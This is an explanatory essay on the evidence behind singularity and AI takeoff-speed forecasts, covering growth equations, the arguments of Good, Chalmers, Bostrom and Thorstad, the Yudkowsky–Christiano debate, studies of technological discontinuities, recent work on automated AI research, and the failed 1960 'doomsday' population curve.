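# The evidence behind forecasts of a technological singularity and of AI takeoff speed

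## What is being forecast, and what would count as evidence

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which technological change becomes so fast that earlier trends no longer predict it. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote the essay that gave the technological singularity its name in 1993. Most forecasts now concern one route to it, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to further development.

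Forecasters often use the same terms for different predictions. An economist who finds that world economic growth has sped up over many centuries may speak of a singularity, and so may an engineer who expects AI to redesign itself within a few years. The economist's data provide little evidence for or against the engineer's claim.

### One word, several claims

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2010) found nine meanings of the term in the literature. The broadest is accelerating change, in which technology grows exponentially or faster and the economy and society change with it. Its best-known proponent is the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Vinge also claimed in his essay that rapid change or superhuman intelligence will make the future impossible to predict. In Good's intelligence explosion, smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback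 loop. Another meaning is infinite progress, in which the rate of progress in some domain reaches infinity at a finite date, though Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, think this plausible.

His remaining five meanings are self-improving technology, the arrival of superintelligence, a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by complexity, and the inflexion point of a long S-shaped curve. Progress stops accelerating at an inflexion point, so in this last sense the singularity is when progress begins to slow.

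Different evidence bears on each claim. Long historical series can show whether change has accelerated. But fitting a curve to them to date a singularity assumes that the singularity will grow out of a large process already under way, and Sandberg concludes that such data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion. A feedback loop that has not yet started would not show up in centuries of population figures. The unpredictability claim is even harder to test. Sandberg also notes that experts forecast the distant future badly even in ordinary times. A run of failed forecasts would therefore not show that a prediction horizon is near.

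Researchers define "intelligence explosion" in different ways. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses it for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) requires only exponential growth in capabilities, although its definition also has each round of AI-built AI arriving "faster and better" than the last, which taken literally would imply faster-than-exponential growth. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, requires only that progress become very fast and sets no threshold. Forethought's *Preparing for the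 Intelligence Explosion* extends the subject from AI to technology in general, with decades of development compressed into years or months.

These differences can change the answer to a yes-or-no question, because exponential growth is a much weaker claim than growth to infinity. From here on, "intelligence explosion" means a sharp acceleration of AI progress, caused by AI improving AI, that compresses years of progress into months or less. "Finite-time singularity" means the mathematical property of a growth equation whose solution reaches infinity at a finite date. The first definition is still somewhat imprecise, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a precise operational test for an intelligence explosion remains future work.

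### Three regimes of growth

One equation captures the difference between growth that slackens and growth that explodes:

dx/dt = k·x^p

In the equation dx/dt = k·x^p, x is the level of whatever is growing, such as technical knowledge or the quality of AI software, dx/dt is its gain per unit of time, and k is a constant that scales that gain. The exponent p determines how strongly the current level affects further gains. Dividing both sides by x gives the proportional growth rate, k·x^(p−1). As x rises, that rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p equals 1, and rises if p is above 1.

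Suppose x starts at 1 and initially grows by 10 per cent a year, so that k = 0.1. With p = 1/2 the solution is (1 + 0.05t)², with t in years. After 20 years x has reached 4 and its growth rate has halved to 5 per cent. It has no ceiling, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With p = 1 growth is exponential, so x doubles every 6.9 years and reaches 7.4 after 20 years. With p = 2 the solution is 1/(1 − 0.1t), which reaches 2 after five years, 10 after nine years and 100 after 9.9 years, and becomes infinite at year ten.

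| Years needed for x to go from | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| 2 to 4 | 11.7 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| 4 to 8 | 16.6 | 6.9 | 1.25 |
| 8 to 16 | 23.4 | 6.9 | 0.63 |

The right-hand column shows hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the level reached, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The doublings take 5 years, 2.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, which add up to 10, so infinitely many fit into ten years. For any p above 1, with x starting at 1, the singularity comes after 1/(k(p − 1)) years. In this example, that is 20 years for p = 1.5 and a century for p = 1.1, while at p = 0.9 there is no singularity. A researcher who knew only that p was between 0.9 and 1.3 could conclude only that the singularity would be at least 33 years away and might never happen.

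Economists would call p an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. Here the input is the present level x and the output is the speed of further progress. With p = 2, a level one per cent higher makes progress about two per cent faster. Elasticities along a chain multiply. Suppose that one per cent more algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability) makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and that one per cent more capability speeds up research by 1.2 per cent. The elasticity through AI is then 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. If existing efficiency also helps research directly with an elasticity of 0.3, the total is 0.9, and the percentage growth rate falls over time because the total is below 1.

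Cunningham and colleagues' central concept is self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up although outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power stay fixed. In their models, it occurs when this sum, the total elasticity, exceeds one. Elasticities can fall as some input runs short, so an acceleration that sustains itself this year may stop next year. Self-sustaining acceleration is also a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, since a growth rate that rises from 10 to 11 per cent would meet it. Chan and colleagues treat it as necessary for an explosion driven by software alone.

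Acceleration does not have to end in a singularity either. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points to the equation dx/dt = x·log(x), whose solution outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. He also imagines a measure of AI that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. If the pattern continues, the measure follows e^(0.05t²), which also stays finite, though a reader of the economic models might mistake it for hyperbolic growth. Rising growth rates are therefore evidence of acceleration but not of a singularity.

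Some growth theorists reject any equation that yields infinite knowledge in finite time. Sandberg thinks this is too strict, because an abstract model doesn't need to hold forever. Ord agrees. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity, and he takes the date at which the equation does so as a sign that some limit missing from the model must take over earlier. A hyperbola can still fit a stretch of history better than an exponential does, and its value as a forecast depends on that fit.

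The shape of a trend also depends on the measure used. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, but Elo is a logarithmic scale of playing strength, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A measure can even reach infinity because of how it is defined. The average time between a system's errors becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100 per cent, which is an ordinary point on a percentage scale. Ord puts the time horizon used by METR, an evaluation organisation, in roughly the same class. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's test, but would leave open what the system could do on other kinds.

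### Measures of takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how long AI takes to get from one stated level of capability to a much higher one, and forecasters choose different levels. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. The research group AI Impacts summarises his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy instead measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. AI that can do every cognitive task is roughly human-level AI, so Davidson's period ends about where Bostrom's starts, and two forecasters who both predict a three-year takeoff could be describing consecutive periods.

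In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) instead defines takeoff speed by economic growth. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year; at 3 per cent, it takes 23 years. One advantage of this test is that statisticians already measure output. Its weakness is that output depends on the use of AI, which can lag well behind what AI can do. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises this objection, arguing that AI could develop gradually and barely affect the economy until it was close to transforming it.

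Two hypothetical cases show how much the measures can disagree. Suppose AI takes fifteen years to go from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to automating all of them, while regulators and cautious firms keep it out of most workplaces. World output grows at 3 per cent a year throughout, then doubles within a year once the barriers fall. The takeoff lasted fifteen years by Davidson's milestones, but it was fast by Christiano's test because output rose by only 13 per cent in the four years before the one-year doubling. Suppose instead that AI crosses the same milestones in six months, but the need to build factories and robots holds growth to 19 per cent a year for four years before output doubles in one. This takeoff is very fast by the milestones but slow by Christiano's test, because output had already doubled over those four years.

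A commenter on the same post works out where the boundary between slow and fast takeoff lies if AI output simply adds to human output. In the example, AI output triples every year and human output grows by 3 per cent a year. When both stand at 100, the total is 200. Four years earlier it was about 90, and a year later it will be about 403. The four-year doubling comes only just before the one-year doubling, so the takeoff would be fast if AI output grew much faster than threefold a year. The commenter adds that the result also depends on how AI research is priced relative to other mental work, and that some reasonable prices would give a fast takeoff and others a slow one.

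### Models, scenarios, conditional results and judgements

A projection model is a set of equations and parameter values that turns stated assumptions into a path over time. Sandberg describes an early one, published by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. In it, spending on AI adds machine researchers to the human ones, and the larger the combined community, the faster computing power per dollar doubles. Sandberg starts the doubling time at four years. The model then reaches a singularity in under five years with spending set at 1, in about eleven years at 0.1, and in more than 21 years at 0.01. All three intervals start when machines approach human problem-solving ability, and the equations don't predict when that will happen. Sandberg values such models mainly because authors have to show their assumptions and readers can see how changing one affects the outcome.

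A scenario is a connected story of what could happen, and it may have no probability attached. Forethought offers three that it finds fairly plausible. In one, AI-written software brings rapid progress that stalls after a roughly thousandfold gain in effective compute (computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms), and faster growth resumes only later, through better chips and more chip factories. If events went differently, that would not show that preparing for the scenario was a mistake.

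Conditional results have the form "if these premises hold, this follows". Chan and colleagues assume that AI has taken over all AI research, that returns to research (the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles) stay at about 1.4, and that no other bottleneck appears. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76 per cent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. If the doubling time kept shrinking at this rate, software quality would become infinite about two months later, which Chan and colleagues rule out on physical grounds. Because the premises can be false even when the arithmetic is correct, evidence for such a result has to include evidence for each premise.

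Judgements are probabilities that people assign after weighing what they know. Forethought estimates a chance of about 50 per cent that the software loop alone would keep accelerating after full automation, and calls its figures "very rough". It drew on data about research returns but did not calculate the number from an equation. A single outcome cannot prove a 50 per cent judgement wrong, so readers can assess a forecaster's reliability only from many judgements with known outcomes. Many published forecasts mix these forms. For instance, an author may choose a model's unknown parameters by judgement and then present one of its runs as a story.

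Peer review tests only some of this. Before a journal accepts a paper, its editor asks a few specialists whether the conclusions follow from the assumptions, whether the methods suit the question, and whether the authors know the earlier work and report their uncertainty fairly. Good reviewers catch errors in algebra and curves with more free parameters than the data can support. They seldom rerun the code, and they cannot check a forecast for 2035 against what happens that year. They can check much of a conditional result, because the author claims only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Their review of a dated forecast does not settle whether its assumptions are true. Later events can settle that, and a hindcast can give an earlier indication. In a hindcast, the tester gives a model only the data up to a past date and compares its forecasts with what followed. A working paper,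 issued before or without a journal's review, may pass such a test where a reviewed article fails it.

Standards also vary by venue. Chan and colleagues cite an automated research system that wrote a paper good enough to pass review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, but caution that workshops can be laxer than the main programme. Publication in a prestigious journal doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a hyperbolic fit to world population in *Science*, titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Sandberg notes that world population stopped following the curve around 1970.

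## The argument for an intelligence explosion and the replies to it

I. J. Good argues for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better ones. He concludes that there would then "unquestionably" be an explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. His earlier *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) required less for the explosion to start, only a machine "good enough" to design a better one.

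Good's argument that a machine able to design a better machine would lead to an intelligence explosion depends on premises he leaves unstated. The machine and all its successors must use that ability, and the improvements must not shrink towards zero. For the process to be fast, each generation must also take little time. In every row of the table below, each machine designs a better one, as Good supposes, but the outcomes differ widely.

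| Gain per generation | Time per generation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2 years every time | A hundredfold gain after about a century |
| 10% every time | 2 years, then 1, then 6 months, and so on | No upper limit, all within 4 years |
| 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on | 2 years every time | Never more than 21% above the start |
| 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on | 2 years, then 1, then 6 months, and so on | The same 21% ceiling, reached within 4 years |

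### Chalmers's premises and the claim about speed

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers supplies most of the missing steps, arguing from three premises. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that, if there is, AI more intelligent than any human will soon follow. The third is that, if such AI exists, there will soon be superintelligence, by which he means AI as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Each premise assumes that nothing stops people or machines from using their abilities, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. He thinks a lack of will is the most likely obstacle.

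Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it too. His second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Programmers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer, but a more accurate copy of a human brain is no more intelligent than the original.

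The third premise rests on the proportionality thesis, Chalmers's term for the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. This thesis rules out the shrinking gains in the lower half of the table. It need not hold forever, because gains of 10 per cent per generation would produce a hundredfold increase in 49 generations. The argument also does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. It would work with a narrower ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, though it would then be unclear which other abilities would increase with it.

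Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis is that Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person designs nothing of importance, even though the difference in their design capacities is, he says, relatively small. Thorstad replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), a peer-reviewed article in *Philosophical Studies*, that this is one observation from the first years of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer. Both criticisms seem right. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* printed 26 responses to Chalmers's original article, and in *The Singularity: A Reply* he was mildly disappointed that none of them focused on the proportionality thesis.

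Even if the thesis is true, it concerns only the size of each gain. The claim about speed depends on a separate premise, that machines beyond the human level will run on hardware much faster than brains, so that each round of design takes less time. Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades, and he allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive. A reader could therefore accept all his premises and still expect a slow takeoff.

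Nick Bostrom tried to derive a speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Thorstad sets it out, intelligence grows at a rate equal to design effort divided by recalcitrance, which is the effort that a further unit of intelligence costs. In Bostrom's example, the machine's design effort rises in step with its intelligence I, and recalcitrance falls as 1/I. If I = 1 marks the point at which the machine contributes as much as its human designers, then

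dI/dt = k·I·(1 + I)

which behaves like the p = 2 case in the previous section once I is large. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. That 18 months is also the doubling time that Bostrom feeds in. He takes it from Moore's law, the long-running doubling of transistor counts about every two years, combined with software progress, and he assumes that human effort stayed roughly constant meanwhile. Thorstad answers that the research effort behind Moore's law grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, a figure he takes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors. Recalcitrance was therefore rising, and with rising recalcitrance Bostrom's equation gives no explosion.

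### Thorstad's objections to fast growth

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes the claim that its intelligence will then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. He argues that such growth would be so unusual that its advocates need to give many excellent reasons for expecting it. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to increase a thousandfold.

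That burden of proof is fair, but its weight depends on the size of the claim. At ten times the present pace, AI companies would make five years of progress in six months. This would count as an intelligence explosion in the sense used here, and it could end long before any machine surpassed human intelligence by as much as humans surpass mice. Someone who finds the claim Thorstad criticizes wildly improbable could find this smaller one much more plausible.

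Thorstad next objects that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The remaining fish are hard for anyone to catch, so replacing human researchers with AI would not help.

Chan and colleagues accept this and build it into their model:

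dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is research labour. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra labour helps. Once AI does all the research, better software means more or better researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. The equation then reduces to the one in the previous section with p = 1 + λ − β, and growth accelerates whenever λ is larger than β. Chan and colleagues average estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. On those figures, ideas get harder to find, but the workforce grows fast enough to more than compensate. The estimates are imprecise, though. Returns to research equal λ divided by β, and for two of the three subfields the 90 per cent interval extends below 1, where progress fades. Thorstad's pond is therefore a good reason for doubt,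 but it cannot settle the matter without measurements.

Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can limit the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps can be made faster and the rest cannot, the algorithm will never run more than ten times as fast. By the same arithmetic, research could speed up at most tenfold if a tenth of the work stayed at human speed, and at most a hundredfold if a hundredth did. Either speedup would be enough for years of progress in months, though a tenfold ceiling would rule out unlimited growth. The ceiling depends on which tasks are hard to automate, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has good data on this.

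The two sides disagree less about physical limits than they seem to. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing them more densely risks overheating, and that new chip factories cost billions. Chalmers agrees that physics sets a limit but thinks human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near it. Chan and colleagues accept that returns to research must eventually fall below 1 and that nobody knows how much progress will come first. Thorstad's examples concern hardware, while most forecasters now discuss a feedback loop in which software improves on a fixed stock of chips. For software, he can say only that algorithms may already be near the best achievable.

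Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the underlying hardware. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey in which Neil Thompson and co-authors examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

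Chalmers had noted that whether the argument succeeds depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If it succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as the logarithm of the first. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so the linear gains in chess and Go are weak evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

Thorstad's objection may still hold if better AI systems add too little research capacity. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, A, though they call this assumption potentially questionable. If the number instead rises as A^s, growth accelerates only if s·λ is larger than β. On their averages, s must exceed 0.72, which means that each doubling of efficiency must add at least 65 per cent to the effective workforce. It may add less, or it may add more than 100 per cent,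 because even a very large number of mediocre researchers might never do the work of one genius. This version of the objection seems the most useful, since research could in principle find the value of s.

### The dispute over abrupt and continuous takeoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano both take the feedback loop seriously, but they have disagreed for years about how suddenly its effects will arrive. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats this as a question of reinvestment, asking how much additional thinking power a mind gains by using its thinking power to improve itself. One of his main pieces of evidence is human evolution. Human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees and have much the same design, yet humans have been to the Moon and chimpanzees have almost no technology.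 AI might cross a similar threshold after a modest change in design. In the paper's last section, Yudkowsky still calls the subject "An Open Problem".

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make, so someone will build AI that improves itself less well before anyone builds AI that improves itself very quickly. The earlier AI will already be valuable enough to attract heavy investment, which will use up the easy improvements. He thinks the chimpanzee comparison is misleading because chimpanzees were not under selection for technological ability. A small change can sharply improve an ability that nobody is trying to improve, but AI companies work directly on the abilities that are profitable.

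Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether competent people are already working hard on the abilities that matter. Christiano expects them to leave few large gains undiscovered, while Yudkowsky expects them to miss important ideas until somebody stumbles on one. Events so far look more like Christiano's picture, in which a useful but inferior version comes first, though a jump in ability could still follow. Chan and colleagues report that AI now writes most of the code inside the companies that build it, while OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

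A continuous takeoff can still be fast. Even the p = 2 curve in the previous section has no jumps.

### What the history of technology adds

Yudkowsky's view would look more plausible if abrupt jumps were common in other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially revised in 2020) aimed to estimate how common they are. Its researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have made such jumps, and completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends. They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, suppose a quantity at 600 has been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800 five years later. That is a hundred years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers counted jumps of more than ten years, called those of at least a hundred "large", and called a jump "robust"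 if they judged by eye that it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

Across 38 trends, AI Impacts found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events and occurred in 12 of the trends, at an average rate of about one per thousand years of trend. Because the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to jump, AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how often technologies in general jump.

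The ten events have varied causes. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) attributes the 1919 leap in transatlantic speed to a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but could not fly far enough to compete with ships, and by the time they could, they were about four times as fast. Nuclear weapons drew on a new source of energy. Over roughly a thousand years, earlier explosives had ranged from about half to twice the strength of TNT, and the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as strong. The Paris Gun of the First World War, which fired shells 25 miles into the air, may have set its record because armies had previously had little reason to shoot so high.

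Both sides can find support in these cases. The Paris Gun fits Christiano's explanation, since few people had been trying to improve that measure. Nuclear weapons suit Yudkowsky better, because armies had wanted stronger explosives for centuries. The study found no jump of more than ten years in either of its two AI cases, which were the rating of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012. However, the trend before AlexNet was based on only two years of results.

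The study measures jumps in years of progress, which makes it a poor guide to AI. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume, the ten-year jump that AI Impacts looks for would be a gain of about a hundred millionfold. A sudden sixfold gain would matter a great deal to anyone worried about takeoff, but AI Impacts would not count it because it equals only about one year of progress.

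Results also depend on which curve researchers extend. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time against a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But the sizes of the Royal Navy's largest warships followed something closer to a hyperbola that would reach infinity in the late 1860s, and against that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Grace's impression is that little happened when the predicted date came. By many measures, about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

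The investigation gives some reason to expect AI to improve without enormous jumps on any one measure. It is less relevant to a feedback loop, which could produce years of progress in months through many ordinary steps in quick succession.

### The argument in its current form

Chan and colleagues published their version of the argument in September 2026. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. This version requires only a machine that is good at AI research, rather than one that outdoes people at everything, as Good's did.

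The possible size of the AI workforce makes the argument more pressing than it was in 1965. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) each day. In one test of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that AI companies now employ. Chan and colleagues say this estimate could be ten times too high or too low. The comparison assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than present systems, and it does not show that so many researchers could work usefully at once.

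Several of the paper's concessions match Thorstad's objections. Diminishing returns could prevent the acceleration, and the available estimates may be too favourable, because computing power grew rapidly over the same years and some of the apparent gains from software may have depended on it. The paper considers only software because new chips and factories take years to build. But researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and the paper finds mixed evidence on whether a shortage would stop the acceleration. Automation may also stay incomplete. One theoretical paper it cites finds that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome the remaining bottlenecks, but this is weaker support for a feedback loop confined to software.

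Training also takes time. The longest runs now last three months or more, so if each generation needed a new run that long, there could be at most four generations a year, however many researchers were available. Developers might avoid this limit by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, but Chan and colleagues do not know how far that can go. They also expect slower progress in fields such as biology, where AI has to wait for results from the physical world. This relates to Chalmers's still open question about which abilities rise together.

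The argument can establish a mechanism for accelerating progress and the conditions it requires. AI must do nearly all of the research, and its contribution must grow faster than the problems get harder. The speed depends on numbers that can't be derived from the argument. Chan and colleagues' figure of 17 months for a tenfold speed-up assumes that λ − β is 0.39. At 0.1 the same equation gives about five years, and below zero progress slows down. The date of full automation also has to be estimated separately. As Chalmers recounts, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. In 2010 Chalmers, reasoning from much the same mechanism, said he would be surprised to see even human-level AI before 2040.

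## Curves fitted to the history of technology, population and output

The feedback argument does not by itself predict when a singularity would occur. Some forecasters have tried to estimate the date by fitting an equation to centuries of data on population, output or technology and extending the curve until it reaches infinity or a threshold they chose.

### The doomsday equation

The best-known attempt also has the clearest outcome, because its date has passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted one formula to them. With N as the number of people and t as the year, it is

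N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent. Its denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. Von Foerster's birthday was also 13 November, and Yakovenko (2025) calls the choice of day a joke in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*.

Standard population models assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his co-authors, who worked in a department of electrical engineering, suspected that people might be different because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population might then protect and feed itself better, and so grow faster. They wrote this as

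dN/dt = a·N^(1 + 1/k)

where a is a constant. The data gave k = 0.99, so the exponent on N is 2.01. This is almost exactly the p = 2 case from the first section, in which the growth rate doubles whenever the level doubles.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.52 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.66 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.1 |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
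| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The formula's population figure was about 7 per cent too low in the year it appeared, 13 per cent too high by 2000 and more than three times the actual figure by 2020. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, put the population a month before the predicted date at around 8.3 billion, when the formula gave about 2 trillion.

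Von Foerster and colleagues gave their date a margin of error of 5.5 years. The margin measures how precisely the 24 estimates determine the date if the formula is right, and doesn't account for the chance that growth would stop following the formula. Even if the formula is right, the margin looks too narrow. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers change the parameters, and a doomsday around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well by eye.

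### When the fit broke

Under the formula, the yearly growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.5 per cent in 1960, 1.7 per cent in 1970, 3.7 per cent in 2000 and 14 per cent in 2020. Actual growth peaked at about 2.1 per cent around 1970 and has since fallen to roughly 1 per cent. The formula therefore stopped matching actual growth in the 1970s. Its totals stayed close to the real population for another two decades because the fast growth of the 1960s had pushed the real population above the formula's figure.

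The population totals alone did not show the change. In 1975 *Science* printed a note in which James Serrin asked whether doomsday was on target, and in 1987 it published another by the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, about halfway to the date. But according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), it began to fall behind around 1993, after two decades in which the equation had done better than most demographers.

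Plotting 1/N instead of world population N would have revealed the problem sooner. If N follows a hyperbola with an exponent of 1, 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. With N in billions, the fall slowed from 0.0060 a year between 1960 and 1974, as the population grew from 3 to 4 billion, to 0.0028 a year between 1987 and 1999 (5 to 6 billion) and 0.0016 a year between 2011 and 2022 (7 to 8 billion). Yakovenko draws this graph and says he knows of no earlier demography paper that did.

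Researchers still date the break differently, depending on what they fit. *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by a general nonlinear dynamical model* (2025) places it around 1970. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) finds that the doomsday formula best describes the first 290 years of the industrial era, and that another pattern describes the last six decades. Yakovenko, who works with totals, sees a departure only after 2000.

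The cause was the demographic transition, the shift from large families and early deaths to small families and long lives. Medicine and better food first cut deaths, which sped up population growth. Then, as people became richer and better educated, they had fewer children. SciTechDaily reports that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. A formula fitted to 24 population totals could not have predicted this, because it includes neither births nor incomes.

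The paper's forecast was conditional. Its subtitle says that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown", and its last pages propose a "peoplo-stat" to hold population steady by roughly halving the birth rate. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and says he wrote it partly to show how hopeless it is to assume that a system's rules will stay fixed. The conditional result was sound, but the condition failed within about ten years.

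In *Physica A*, Yakovenko proposes a revised curve that follows the hyperbola from 1700 to 2000, with the singularity moved to 2030, but then slows to a peak of 8.23 billion people in that year. DeGeurin's figure of 8.3 billion is already above this peak, although Yakovenko fitted his curve to World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the United Nations'. United Nations demographers, who project births and deaths separately, expect the population to keep growing to more than 10 billion in the 2080s.

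### From population to economic output

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the economist Michael Kremer gave the population curve an economic explanation. He assumed that technology limits how many people the land can feed, so that population expands whenever technology improves. He also assumed that each person has the same small chance of having a useful idea, which everybody else can then copy. More people therefore means faster improvement, and the two assumptions together give

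dN/dt = c·N²

which is von Foerster's equation with the exponent rounded to 2.

Kremer took population estimates from one million BC to 1990 and found that the growth rate rose by about half a percentage point for each additional billion people. By that rule, a population of 3 billion in 1960 would have become infinite around 2024, though Kremer did not calculate a doomsday date himself. The 2024 date is close to 2026, but it is not independent confirmation because both curves were fitted to much the same history.

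Kremer also tested the theory without fitting a curve, by comparing regions that had been isolated from one another. Around 12,000 years ago, melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by the time European ships reconnected them. The regions' technological levels did follow the order of their size, and the people of Flinders Island, the smallest, had died out. This is evidence for the mechanism, but there are only five cases, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

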